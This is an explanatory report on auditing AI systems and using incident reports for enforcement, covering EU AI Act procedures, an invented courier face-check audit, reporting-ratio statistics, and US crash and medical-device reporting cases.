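4. **Compare the relevant items with the provider's risk file.** A risk is fully covered only if the file identifies it specifically, names a control and contains evidence that the control works.
5. **Turn each unexplained gap into a question or a test.** A question is enough if the provider may have the evidence elsewhere. Otherwise someone has to run a test, and should decide what counts as a pass before seeing the result.
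6. **Record why other items were dismissed.** A sentence for each is usually enough. Later readers can then tell a risk that the auditor considered from one that the auditor never found, and can reconsider it if the system changes.

Benbouzid and colleagues distinguish evidence that the developer discloses from evidence that auditors obtain by experimenting on the system. The fourth step relies on disclosure and the fifth often requires experiments, so an auditor who can only read documents will be left with a list of unanswered questions. Independent auditors usually cannot read the risk file either, but they can use the instructions for use instead if the system is in the EU's public register.

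### An invented example: a face check for couriers

Suppose a small company develops a face check for food delivery platforms. A courier takes a selfie at the start of each shift, and the software compares it with a registered photo. A courier who fails can try once more. After a second failure, the platform suspends the account until a staff member reviews the case.

Like Uber's check, the product only verifies identity, so it falls outside the Act's biometric category. It is still likely to be high-risk under the employment category because of the suspensions. The company can therefore assess the product without a notified body, but it hires an auditor to help.

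The auditor searches for face recognition and platform work and finds the record of Uber's identity checks, which failed to recognise some minority ethnic drivers, some of whom lost their jobs as a result. The auditor adds risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, whose categories include privacy, security, overreliance and lack of robustness, then removes overlaps, leaving six risks. The contents of the company's file and all the results below are invented.

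| Retrieved risk | Source | Covered in the file? | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software wrongly rejects minority ethnic couriers more often | Uber record | Partly: overall error rate only | Measures wrongful rejections for each group |
| Two wrongful rejections cost a courier their work | Uber record | No | Replays real attempts and counts wrongful suspensions |
| Staff confirm wrongful suspensions | Uber record; MIT category for overreliance | Partly: describes the review but gives no results | Gives reviewers cases with known answers |
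| The check fails in rain or poor light | MIT category for robustness | Yes | Reads the test report |
| Someone fools the check with a photo | MIT category for security | Yes | Reads the test report |
| Someone steals the stored photos | MIT category for privacy | Yes | Reads the security review |

The file fully covers three of the six risks, or 50%. The auditor should give this percentage little weight, because splitting the security risk into five kinds of attack would raise it to 70% without making any courier safer. It matters more that all three gaps concern people losing their work.

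According to the file, the software wrongly rejects 1.3% of genuine selfies, which is below the company's limit of 2%. The auditor's test finds a rate of 1% for the 90% of couriers from the majority population and 4% for the 10% from ethnic minorities. The average is still 1.3%:

> 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 4% = 1.3%

The company's figure was correct, but it hid a fourfold difference.

The rule about second attempts could make that difference much larger. If the two attempts were independent, the chance of failing both would be the square of the error rate, or 0.01% for majority couriers and 0.16% for minority couriers. Over 250 shifts a year, this would mean about 25 wrongful suspensions per 1,000 majority couriers and 400 per 1,000 minority couriers. But a courier who retries in the same light will probably fail for the same reason. Both numbers would then be higher and the ratio between them smaller,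 so the auditor replays real pairs of attempts instead of relying on this calculation.

The test also has to include enough people. If the company had tested only 50 minority couriers and found no errors, the true error rate could still be almost 6% at the usual 95% confidence level. Collecting ethnic data for a larger test is legally sensitive, but the amended Act allows it in exceptional cases where other data would not work, provided the company applies safeguards and later deletes the data.

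For the third gap, the auditor gives reviewers a mix of wrongful rejections and real impostors and measures how many wrongful suspensions they overturn. The Uber record provides no reason to assume that reviewers will catch these errors.

The search also returns a case where police arrested the wrong person after searching a large photo database. The auditor rejects it as a precedent because the harmful error in that case was a false match, while the couriers are harmed by false rejections. But the auditor notes that both errors could come from training data with too few dark-skinned faces, which the first test already addresses.

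The company could make the software less strict so that it rejects fewer genuine couriers, but it would then accept more impostors. The auditor would therefore need to repeat the security test after the change, even though the original file covered the risk of impostors.

### Evidence on whether this improves audits

No published experiment appears to have compared audits that use incident records with audits that do not. The available studies cover only parts of the method.

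Benbouzid and colleagues tested their procedure in two pilots. They had no suitable collection of past failures, so they used questions from the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, a European Commission checklist, and sorted them by the stage of development they applied to.

The first pilot concerned software that recommends settings for a safety-related mechanical system. The auditors worked with the product owner, the lead developer and the lead interface designer. The questions led them to examine the interface, where they found that engineers could not see how uncertain the recommendations were. They suggested logging which settings the engineers chose, and sometimes shuffling the recommendations to see whether engineers picked the top one even when a better one was available. The second pilot concerned the vision system of GARMI, a robot that helps elderly people with rehabilitation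 exercises and stops when it detects pain in a patient's face. The robot was still a research project, and the developers had not yet documented its data and models well enough for a full audit.

The pilots show that auditors can use a filtered list of questions to find practical problems. They had no comparison group, so an experienced auditor might have found the same problems without the list. They also tested general questions, not incidents. Benbouzid and colleagues considered the AIAAIC repository useful for an overview but insufficient for an audit. They wanted each record to include which controls failed and which worked, the conditions under which the incident occurred, its actual impact and estimated cost, and similar cases.

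The Nokia Bell Labs work on an impact assessment template is weaker evidence because it is based on consultations with practitioners and compliance experts. Their feedback can show whether they find the template's questions relevant and understandable, but not whether they discover more risks with the template than without it. Testing that would require giving a system with known faults to two groups, only one of which has the template.

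*Whose Risks Count?* comes closest to testing the fourth step on a large scale. It compares incidents with the risks that companies describe to investors in filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It started with 9,001 incidents from the AIID, AIAAIC and OECD collections and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports before and after the event. Language models assigned the incidents and filings to the MIT repository's risk types, and the researchers checked whether each incident's risk type appeared in the company's filings.

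| Did the filings mention this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

Companies' filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. In 82 discrimination incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of risk beforehand, and it did so afterward in only one case.

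The companies' internal risk files may have been complete despite these gaps. SEC rules require companies to disclose risks that matter to investors, whereas Article 9 concerns risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A company could test carefully for discrimination and still not mention it to shareholders. The result also depends on how broadly one defines a match. The share of incidents missing from the filings fell from 50% to 42% when matches were based on the repository's seven broad domains instead of its 24 risk types. It was still 26% even when any mention of harm from AI counted as a match.

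The study supports being strict about what counts as covered. Almost half of the valid matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. For 845 incidents, companies disclosed the risk type both before and after the incident. In 45% of these cases they left the relevant passage unchanged, and in 44% they changed it without adding anything about the risk. An auditor who accepts a general warning in a risk file could mistake a mention of the problem for evidence that the provider has dealt with it.

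### Auditing without full access

Hartmann and colleagues mention an independent audit of an algorithm used by Austria's employment service, in which the researchers received documents but no wider access.

Eticas, a Spanish organisation, carried out an external audit of VioGén, the Spanish police's system for domestic violence cases. It had no access to the software's inner workings and relied on public information and interviews with women whom the police had assessed.

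Such interviews can reveal problems that a technical file would miss, such as a frightened woman misunderstanding a question or an officer hurrying her through the form. They cannot show how much a particular answer changed her score. To measure that, someone would have to vary the answers and run the software again.

A risk knowledge base can help outside auditors decide what to ask. If records from other countries showed that officers rarely overrule such software, an auditor could ask women whether the officer discussed the score with them and ask the ministry how often officers change the scores. If the ministry refused to answer, an authority with greater powers would know which specific evidence to request, though the refusal would not prove a fault.

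### Box-ticking, anchoring and new failures

Lists of past incidents could encourage providers to write for the auditor. A provider that knows which databases an auditor will search can mention every likely result and appear to have covered them all. *Whose Risks Count?* describes a precedent from cybersecurity. Companies that disclosed cyber risks had been more likely to suffer breaches later, but this link weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011, and the disclosures became less informative, because companies began to disclose such risks regardless of their exposure.

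Box-ticking may become more common because the European standards bodies are also preparing a checklist for AI risk management, according to Portail Qualité's list of their projects. Auditors can respond by counting test results instead of mentions, and by repeating some of the tests themselves. Benbouzid and colleagues recommend that developers write a structured argument for why their system is good enough to use. Auditors can then use incidents to challenge the argument's assumptions. For example, if the maker of the courier check argued that manual review prevents unfair suspensions, auditors could cite the Uber record as a reason to demand proof. This makes box-ticking harder, but under internal control the provider still chooses who judges the argument.

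Past incidents may also narrow an auditor's attention. After reading about Uber, an auditor might spend most of the budget on ethnic bias and hardly consider couriers whose faces have changed after an accident or illness. A simple precaution is to list possible harms before searching the database, then add any others the search turns up. A second auditor could write the initial list without seeing the search results. These precautions are cheap and plausible, but the studies described above did not test them.

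A list of past incidents cannot include a failure that has never happened, though an auditor without a list might also miss it. This limitation matters most when following up old incidents takes time that the auditor would otherwise spend exploring the system. An audit plan should therefore reserve time for open-ended testing and for interviews with the people affected. For example, couriers may know that the app freezes on cheap phones and records the freeze as a failed check, even if no incident database contains such a case.

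Benbouzid and colleagues warn that tests designed for one system make audits harder to compare. To reduce this problem, auditors could run a common set of tests, based on past incidents, on all similar products and then add individual tests. Some new failures will still appear only in use. To catch these, Benbouzid and colleagues suggest building automatic checks into the system, such as calculating a fairness measure after every batch of results and recording when it falls below a set limit. For the courier check, this could reveal that the system had started to reject older workers after a software update, even if nobody had thought to test for age before sale.

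## Finding patterns in reports: evidence from cars and medical devices

A single report of a biased ranking, or of a car braking for no reason, may describe a rare event. An authority with hundreds of reports can check whether one product causes more problems than similar ones. Regulators of cars and medical devices have long done this, and both now receive reports about products that contain AI.

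### Incident rates and reporting ratios

The most direct measure is the incident rate:

> incident rate = incidents in a period ÷ amount of use in the same period

A robotaxi company with 30 crashes in 10 million miles has a rate of 3 crashes per million miles. Unlike a count of database entries, the rate does not make a product look worse just because more people use it. But comparisons between products still depend on the unit of use. An authority could measure use of a ranking tool in hiring rounds or in applicants, and a tool that employers use for a few very large rounds will look worse per round than per applicant.

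Often only the company knows how much people use its product. Drug safety specialists have the same difficulty, and one of their standard measures needs nothing but the reports. The proportional reporting ratio compares the share of one harm among reports on one product with its share among reports on all other products:

> proportional reporting ratio = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)]

In this invented example, an authority has 640 reports about ranking tools:

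| | Age discrimination | Anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | a = 12 | b = 28 | 40 |
| All other tools | c = 30 | d = 570 | 600 |

Age discrimination makes up 30% of the reports on tool A and 5% of the reports on other tools, so the ratio is 6. If tool A's reports had the same mix as the others, only about two of the 40 would concern age. To see whether chance could explain the difference, the authority can calculate the standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm:

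> √(1/12 − 1/40 + 1/30 − 1/600) = 0.3

This gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3.3 to 10.8, so chance is an unlikely explanation if the reports are independent, which they may not be. If the 12 reports describe only three events, each reported four times, the ratio falls to about 1.9 and chance becomes a plausible explanation.

The ratio stays the same if people under-report every type of harm from a tool at the same rate. For example, if they report only half of tool A's incidents for each type of harm, both a and b fall by half.

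But a ratio of 6 does not mean that tool A is six times as likely to discriminate, because the 12 reports could come from a thousand applicants or ten million. The ratio also depends on what else people complain about. If tool A started crashing constantly and employers sent in 200 more reports about that, age discrimination would account for 12 of 240 reports, or 5%, and the ratio would drop to 1, even though the tool treated older applicants exactly as before. A fault that most tools share, perhaps because they run on the same biased model, would not produce a high ratio either. And a widely reported lawsuit could raise the ratio by prompting more applicants to complain.

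A high ratio is therefore a reason to read the reports and question the provider. An authority that calculates many ratios should also expect false alarms. With 50 tools and 20 types of harm, there are 1,000 ratios, and about 25 would look significantly high by chance even if all the tools were equally good.

### How US crash reporting works

Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The current rules, in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and cover two kinds of technology. Automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, do all the driving in at least some conditions. Level 2 driver assistance systems control steering and speed, but the driver must keep watching the road.

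The duty applies only to companies that NHTSA has named, including carmakers, software developers and robotaxi operators. There were 106 in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). They must report a crash on a public road if the system was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds before it, even if the software handed control back to the driver just before impact.

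| What happened | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, an air bag deployed, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A tow truck removed a vehicle | Within 5 days | No report on this ground alone |
| Only property damage, probably above $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
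| Less damage, but the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | By the 15th of the next month | No report |

The five days start when the company receives notice of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified the facts. The company also does not have to decide whether its software was at fault, whereas a provider under the AI Act has to consider whether its system probably caused the harm. This makes it harder for companies to argue that an event was not reportable. A company that fails to report fully and on time risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

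The 2025 amendment made the rules less demanding. Companies previously had one day to report deaths, hospital cases and collisions with pedestrians or cyclists, and had to update the report within ten days. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the one-day limit forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, while the agency's own follow-up often began several days later. Companies now send updates only when they have new information about certain fields. The amendment also dropped Level 2 crashes whose only reportable feature was a tow-away, some minor crashes of automated vehicles, and most duplicate reports by several companies about one crash. NHTSA estimates that reporting now takes companies 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319.

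Most of these changes probably do little to hinder investigators. One exception may be the end of the monthly report in which a company confirmed that it had no crashes to declare. When a company reports nothing for a month, NHTSA no longer has a statement that it could later prove false. The amendment also makes trends harder to interpret, because a fall in crash reports after June 2025 could result from the narrower rules alone.

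NHTSA expects about 9,100 initial reports a year. Its older early-warning system was much less useful for automated driving because manufacturers reported deaths and injuries only quarterly, and only if someone had alleged a defect. Those reports also did not show which vehicles had automated systems.

The reports still contain no mileage. When commenters asked for it in 2026, NHTSA declined, describing the order as "an early-warning mechanism" and not a way to compare companies. The agency can ask for mileage once it opens an investigation. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the page where the agency publishes the data, warns that counts also depend on how companies learn of crashes. A manufacturer whose cars transmit crash data will report more crashes than one that has to wait for customers to call. A proportional reporting ratio would only partly correct for this, because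 the mix of reports can also differ between manufacturers. Transmitted data may show that an air bag deployed but not whether anyone was hurt.

### From crash reports to recalls

A few reports about Zoox, a robotaxi developer, led to a repair. According to NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), the agency opened an investigation on 10 May 2024 because of what it found when it reviewed reports under the order. Zoox vehicles had braked suddenly and other road users had run into them. There were only 258 vehicles, so NHTSA could not have relied on statistics. It asked Zoox for data on every time the software had braked harder than certain thresholds, and concluded that the vehicles had contributed to four collisions, three of which injured someone. Zoox had reported three of the four under the order, and the other did not have to be reported.

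Zoox had installed new software in all the affected vehicles by 7 November 2024. It filed a formal recall in March 2025, stating that the old software may have wrongly anticipated collisions and braked too hard. NHTSA closed the case on 31 March, after Zoox presented data showing that the update had fixed the problem. The reports gave NHTSA a reason to investigate, but the braking data, which the public could not have obtained, showed how often the fault occurred and whether the repair worked.

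The investigation of Waymo, which also began in May 2024, drew on public sources as well. Waymo had reported collisions with objects such as gates and chains. NHTSA learned from public reports that Waymo cars had also driven in oncoming lanes and entered construction zones. Companies do not have to report such incidents if the car hits nothing. NHTSA opened the case with 22 reports and soon identified nine more. It closed the case in July 2025 after two recalls, according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025). One recall followed a collision with a utility pole, and the other updated more than 1,200 vehicles to help them detect chains and gates.

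Tesla's case shows the limits of companies' own reporting. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Level 2 system, after four reported crashes in glare, fog or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that the number of relevant incidents grew to nine. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software either did not detect that its cameras' view was impaired or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's own analysis suggested that an updated warning system might have affected three of the nine incidents.

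The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, but Tesla did not submit its report until 27 June 2024. The reporting deadline depends on when Tesla received notice of the crash, so these dates alone do not prove that it broke the rules. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which often precedes a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

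The recalls might have happened even without mandatory reports. Zoox, for example, might have found the braking fault by itself. But the agency's files show that the reports prompted the Zoox and Tesla investigations, which is more direct evidence than anyone has for AI incident databases.

Outsiders learn less from the same reports because companies can ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the software version, the crash narrative, and whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, question how much the public can learn from records redacted this way. Without the software version, an independent auditor cannot check whether crashes stopped after an update.

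### The penalty for Cruise's incomplete reports

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit the pedestrian and stopped, then moved off again and dragged them for about 20 feet. NHTSA's *Consent Order*, signed in September 2024, explains that Cruise left the dragging out of both its one-day and ten-day reports. Cruise first described it in an update on 3 November.

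Cruise had given NHTSA a video of the whole event before filing the first report, so the agency could compare the two. An analyst with only the written report would have classified the case as a collision and missed the more serious failure, that the car started moving with a person underneath it.

Cruise agreed to pay a civil penalty of $1.5 million. It also had to review its earlier reports, and it amended four that lacked necessary details about low-speed crashes. For two years, it was to report every 90 days on its software updates, its traffic violations, and the number of vehicles and miles driven in each postal area. This gave NHTSA usage data that it does not collect from other companies. But NHTSA had little time to gather it because, as Newsday reported, General Motors later stopped funding the business.

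The penalty was for poor reporting, not for the crash. Cruise had already recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, and California had revoked the company's licence to run them without drivers, according to Fortune (2024).

### What the FDA's database shows about AI devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports about medical devices in a database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. The reports therefore include some near misses, which the AI Act's definition of a serious incident excludes.

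*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 devices with AI functions to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products accounted for 63% of the reports: a bioMérieux laboratory system that identifies microorganisms (319 reports) and a DarioHealth blood glucose monitor (275). The paper also attributes more than 98% of the reports to fewer than five devices, but this is inconsistent with its own table, in which the four largest product categories together account for 82%.

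These numbers do not show that the two products are unsafe. Nobody knows how often people used each device, and Babic and colleagues point out that the two companies may be more diligent about reporting. By contrast, a platform for monitoring patients' heart rates had only two reports, but in both cases it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

The table of results also contains enough data to calculate a real proportional reporting ratio. Injuries were recorded in 42 of the 275 reports on the glucose monitor, compared with 42 of the 668 reports on all other products, which gives a ratio of about 2.4. This is weak evidence that the monitor is dangerous, because patients use it on themselves at home, while a large share of the comparison reports concern a laboratory machine that never touches a patient. Many of the monitor's reports also describe user errors, such as using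 an expired cartridge of test strips.

Important fields were often empty, and more often for AI devices than for devices in general:

| Missing information | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The 73% may be too high, since the counts in the paper give 65%. Either way, the gap is serious for AI, because a device may work well in one hospital and badly in another with different patients. Even mandatory reports were not always complete. DarioHealth sometimes tried to get more details from customers, who refused or did not reply.

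The database labels each event as a malfunction, an injury or a death. Counting these labels without reading the descriptions can mislead, because the device may not have caused the harm. Both deaths in the sample were of glucose monitor users, and neither description indicated that the device was to blame. In another case, a heart analysis wrongly came back negative and the patient later needed urgent treatment. The manufacturer reported an injury, then found that a human analyst had made the mistake.

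More detailed problem codes do not isolate AI either. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorted reports into 27 international categories of device problem, one of which covers both ordinary software and AI. The paper retrieved the reports by searching for manufacturer and device names.

Some failures do not fit into a report about one patient. If a device estimates an 80% chance of disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the estimate may still be correct, because one in five such patients should be healthy. But if the device gives the same estimate to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, its estimates are far too high, and no individual report would show this. Nor would an individual report show that a device makes more errors for one ethnic group, or that it is gradually becoming less accurate as the patient population changes.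 If doctors find a tool useless and ignore it, probably nobody will report anything.

### Which conditions AI databases lack

The car and device systems met four conditions for useful reports to very different degrees.

| Condition | NHTSA crash reports | FDA device reports | Public AI incident databases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting | Yes, for named companies | Yes | No |
| Identifiable products | Yes, though the public may not see the software version | Yes, but AI devices are hard to pick out | Often not |
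| Usage data | Only on request | No | No |
| Power to follow up | Strong: data requests and penalties | Little checking of what companies submit | None |

The power to follow up on reports seems to have mattered most. NHTSA opened the Zoox, Waymo and Tesla investigations even though the reports did not include mileage, and it then found further incidents in all three. Editors of AI incident databases, who depend mainly on news coverage, can search for similar cases but cannot make a company search its logs.

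NHTSA can also trace software that runs inside another company's product. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, describes crashes involving driver assistance software that owners add to cars from other manufacturers. The agency's order names comma.ai as a company that must report, so investigators can group the crashes by software instead of by brand of car. AI databases seldom let investigators group incidents by the general-purpose model inside a hiring tool.

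Finding a braking fault did not require usage data, but deciding which of two products is safer does. The AI Act's draft report form has no question about how often customers use the system, but an authority could request that figure when it follows up on a report.

Hiring software will need more than a copy of the crash rules, because a biased ranking is less obvious than a collision. Like the patient with the 80% estimate, a rejected applicant cannot tell from one result whether the system is wrong. For medical AI, Babic and colleagues suggest quarterly reports on performance and on major changes to training data or conditions of use. The maker of a ranking tool could similarly report how many applicants each version ranked and what share of the men and of the women it shortlisted. An authority could then calculate the difference without waiting for complaints.

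## From a report to an enforcement decision

An authority can start an AI Act case with very little evidence, but it needs much more to order a company to change or withdraw a product. Similarly, in NHTSA's robotaxi cases, a few reports raised a suspicion and data from the companies settled it. No high-risk case under the Act has got that far, because the main duties do not apply until December 2027. The steps below follow an invented case from 2029, in which an authority suspects that a ranking tool, first sold in 2028, places women lower than equally qualified men.

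### Deciding whether to investigate

The suspicion could begin with a serious incident report from the provider, a complaint or a database entry. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that a company has infringed the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. A database entry is a legitimate starting point even if it relies only on newspaper articles. The EU's general law on market surveillance, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, applies to AI systems and lists the media among the sources authorities should consider when choosing what to check.

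Before contacting anyone, an inspector can use the knowledge base and the public register to answer some basic questions:

- Does the Act apply, or is the tool exempt because the same model was already on sale before 2 December 2027?
- Which authority supervises the provider, and which supervises the employers who use the tool?
- Do the product name and version in the record match what is on sale now?
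- Do other records describe the same event, or the same fault in another product?

If the record names no product, the inspector may have to stop here, or ask the journalist or complainant for more.

### Documents, tests and source code

The inspector should ask for the logs first, because employers may lawfully delete them after six months. The inspector can request the risk management file, the technical documentation and the data sets a little later. The text reproduced by Osborne Clarke allows authorities to examine these remotely through a programming interface, so an inspector could count the women in the training data without copying thousands of job applications. Under Regulation 2019/1020, the authority can also ask which of the company's other products have the same technical characteristics, so a report about one tool can lead to related ones.

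The next step is to test the system. The same regulation lets authorities buy products under a false identity and reverse-engineer them to obtain evidence, and Article 74 of the AI Act lets them do this remotely. An inspector could subscribe to the ranking tool under an invented company's name and submit applications to it.

Suppose the inspector submits 2,000 applications in two versions that differ only in the applicant's name and other signs of gender. In 1,000 pairs, the two versions receive the same rank. In the other 1,000, the woman's version ranks lower 620 times and higher 380 times. If gender made no difference, each figure would rarely differ from 500 by more than about 30. The inspector should also submit some applications twice unchanged, because a tool built on a language model may rank identical applications differently.

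Examining source code is a last resort, for the reasons given earlier. It might become necessary if the provider's documents state that the software removes all signs of gender before ranking, but the test shows that gender still affects the result. The code could show whether the removal step runs at all.

### Ordering a provider to act

The formal evaluation can take one of two routes, and the AI Omnibus changed neither of them.

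Article 79 applies if the authority has sufficient reason to consider that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The risk must go beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the system's purpose. The authority then checks the system against all of the Act's requirements, paying particular attention to vulnerable groups, and works with the equality body if fundamental rights are at risk. If it finds a breach, it must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days, or sooner if the authority or another product law sets a shorter period.

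That is little time to retrain and retest a ranking model. A provider that needs longer may have to take the tool off the market until the repair is ready. If the provider doesn't take adequate action, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country and must notify the Commission and the other Member States. The notification has to identify the system, the alleged breach, the risk and the provider's counterarguments, which would make it an unusually complete record for a knowledge base. The measure stands if nobody objects within three months. Otherwise the Commission decides whether it was justified.

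**Article 80** covers systems that a provider has wrongly classified as not high-risk. Suppose the maker of the ranking tool registered it as performing a narrow procedural task, but incident records show employers using it to reject people. The authority then has sufficient reason to examine the classification. If it finds that the system is high-risk, the provider must bring it into compliance, and can be fined if it misclassified the system deliberately to avoid the rules.

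An authority can also order measures under Article 82, after consulting the fundamental rights body, when a system passes every legal check but is still dangerous. This could matter for a harm that no standard anticipated, because a provider cannot defend itself merely by showing that its file was complete.

For most breaches by providers or deployers of high-risk systems, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for giving an authority incorrect or misleading answers is €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, and the amending text in the Official Journal of the European Union extends this rule to somewhat larger companies. A provider with 500 employees and a turnover of €100 million now faces a maximum fine of €3 million for most breaches,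 down from €15 million.

The Act's list of duties whose breach carries the 3% fine does not include the duty to report serious incidents. If a provider hides an incident from a national authority, the penalty will therefore depend largely on national law. The AI Office, by contrast, can impose the 3% fine for any breach of the Act by a company it supervises.

### Cases for the AI Office

The general rule is that the AI Office supervises a provider whose system runs on its own general-purpose model. The Omnibus makes more exceptions to this than the one for Annex I products:

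| System | Who supervises the provider |
|---|---|
| Ranking tool built on another company's model | National authority |
| Ranking tool built on the provider's own general-purpose model | AI Office |
| Software that controls an electricity grid | National authority |
| A bank's own credit-scoring system | Normally the financial supervisor |
| Tool that helps judges apply the law | National authority |
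| AI feature within a very large online platform or search engine | AI Office |

The exceptions in the third, fourth and fifth rows apply even if one company made both the model and the system. The last row is coming to cover more systems. On 31 August 2026, the Commission announced that it would classify ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026).

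If a national authority suspects a provider under the AI Office's supervision, it can ask the Office to assess the matter. The request must name the provider, describe the facts, identify the provisions it may have breached and give well-founded reasons for the suspicion, including any harm. A well-kept incident record would supply most of this. The AI Office then has four months to announce that it will act or explain why it won't, but it has no deadline for finishing the case.

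A four-month wait is long when logs may be deleted after six months, so the Omnibus lets the AI Office order a company to retain any data and documents the Office needs. The AI Office can also order the company to provide access to its system and explain how it works. The Omnibus does not give national authorities the same explicit retention power, but they can still ask the employer for its logs while they wait, since most employers remain under national supervision.

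The AI Office can request information even before it opens an investigation, either by simple request or by formal decision. A company may ignore a simple request, but if it replies, it can be fined for incorrect or misleading information. If the request is made by formal decision, the company must reply, and it can also be fined for leaving something out. An investigator who cites a reply should note which kind of request produced it, because this affects how far the reply can be relied on.

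During an inspection, officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and seal rooms. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may ask why the Office suspects a breach and how serious it is, but may not demand the case file. Officials cannot use this power to enter premises outside the EU, so remote inspections and orders for access will probably matter more for a company whose engineers and servers are in California.

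A company can offer commitments to end the case, such as retraining the model and publishing test results every six months. If the Office accepts them, they become binding. The Office can reopen the case if the facts change, the company breaks its commitments, or the information it supplied was wrong or incomplete. If the Office accepts no commitments, it sends the company its preliminary findings before deciding whether there was a breach.

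To force a company to cooperate, the Office can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with an annual turnover of €1 billion, that is about €137,000 a day. The Office has five years to act after an infringement ends.

Article 75d requires the Office to publish its decisions on commitments and breaches, including the names of the companies. Decisions to close a case without finding a breach come under the same provisions, so they should be public too. These closure decisions would be valuable in a knowledge base because the people who run incident databases rarely find out that an allegation was unfounded.

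Under the new arrangement, the AI Office is responsible for any outside assessment that a system under its supervision needs before sale, although notified bodies carry out the assessment on its behalf. This calls for some caution because, if the system later causes harm, the Office may have to investigate a product whose approval it oversaw.

### Records for equality bodies

The applicant who complained in the invented case might have gone to an equality body instead. These bodies know discrimination law well but often cannot inspect software. Article 77 lets them obtain records through the market surveillance authority. For the ranking tool, those records could include the provider's bias tests and the employer's logs.

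The original article covered only high-risk systems in Annex III. The amended version drops this limit, so an equality body could also ask for a provider's reasons for classifying a tool as not high-risk. Going through the market surveillance authority adds a step, and the Act sets no fixed deadline for the reply. But the Omnibus preserves any power an equality body already has under other laws to ask companies directly.

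The requirement for a machine-readable format can save a lot of work. If the authority sends the logs of 50,000 rankings as a table, an analyst can calculate the shortlisting rates of men and women immediately. The same calculation from scanned pages would take weeks. However, the Act does not prescribe common field names, so anyone comparing the tool with a competitor's would still have to check that "stage 2" in one file means the same as "shortlist" in the other.

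If the documents are not enough to decide the matter, the equality body can ask the authority to organise a technical test of a high-risk system. The authority must organise the test within a reasonable time and involve the equality body closely. The right to request a test may be the most important part of the article, because a provider that never measured discrimination has no useful document to hand over.

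### What it takes to prove a breach

The Act uses different words for the grounds that an authority needs at each step, and it defines none of them.

| Step | Grounds needed |
|---|---|
| Search public records | None |
| Request documentation and data | Relevant to the authority's task and limited to what it needs |
| AI Office opens an investigation | Reasonable grounds to suspect a breach |
| National authority asks the AI Office to act and receives a reply within four months | Well-founded and sufficient reasons to suspect a breach |
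| Evaluation under Article 79 or 80 | Sufficient reason to consider that the system presents a risk, or is high-risk |
| Access to source code | Necessary, and other methods have failed or run out |
| Order to correct or withdraw the system after an Article 79 evaluation | A finding that the system does not comply |

A detailed press report could meet any of the grounds for opening a case, particularly if several independent sources support it. It could hardly establish a breach. Regulation 2019/1020 lets national authorities use any kind of information as evidence, so the difficulty is not that a news story is inadmissible. It simply says too little about the software. Each kind of record contributes something different:

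| Record | What it can show about the ranking tool | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Press-based entry | Someone alleged bias; similar tools have had the same problem | Whether the allegation is true, and of which version |
| Company report | When the company knew, which version was in use, what it thinks went wrong | Whether its explanation is complete |
| Log | What the tool did with a particular application, if the provider designed it to record this | Why, and what a man would have received |
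| Repeated test | Whether gender changes the ranking, and how often | Whether the version tested is the one that ranked the complainant |

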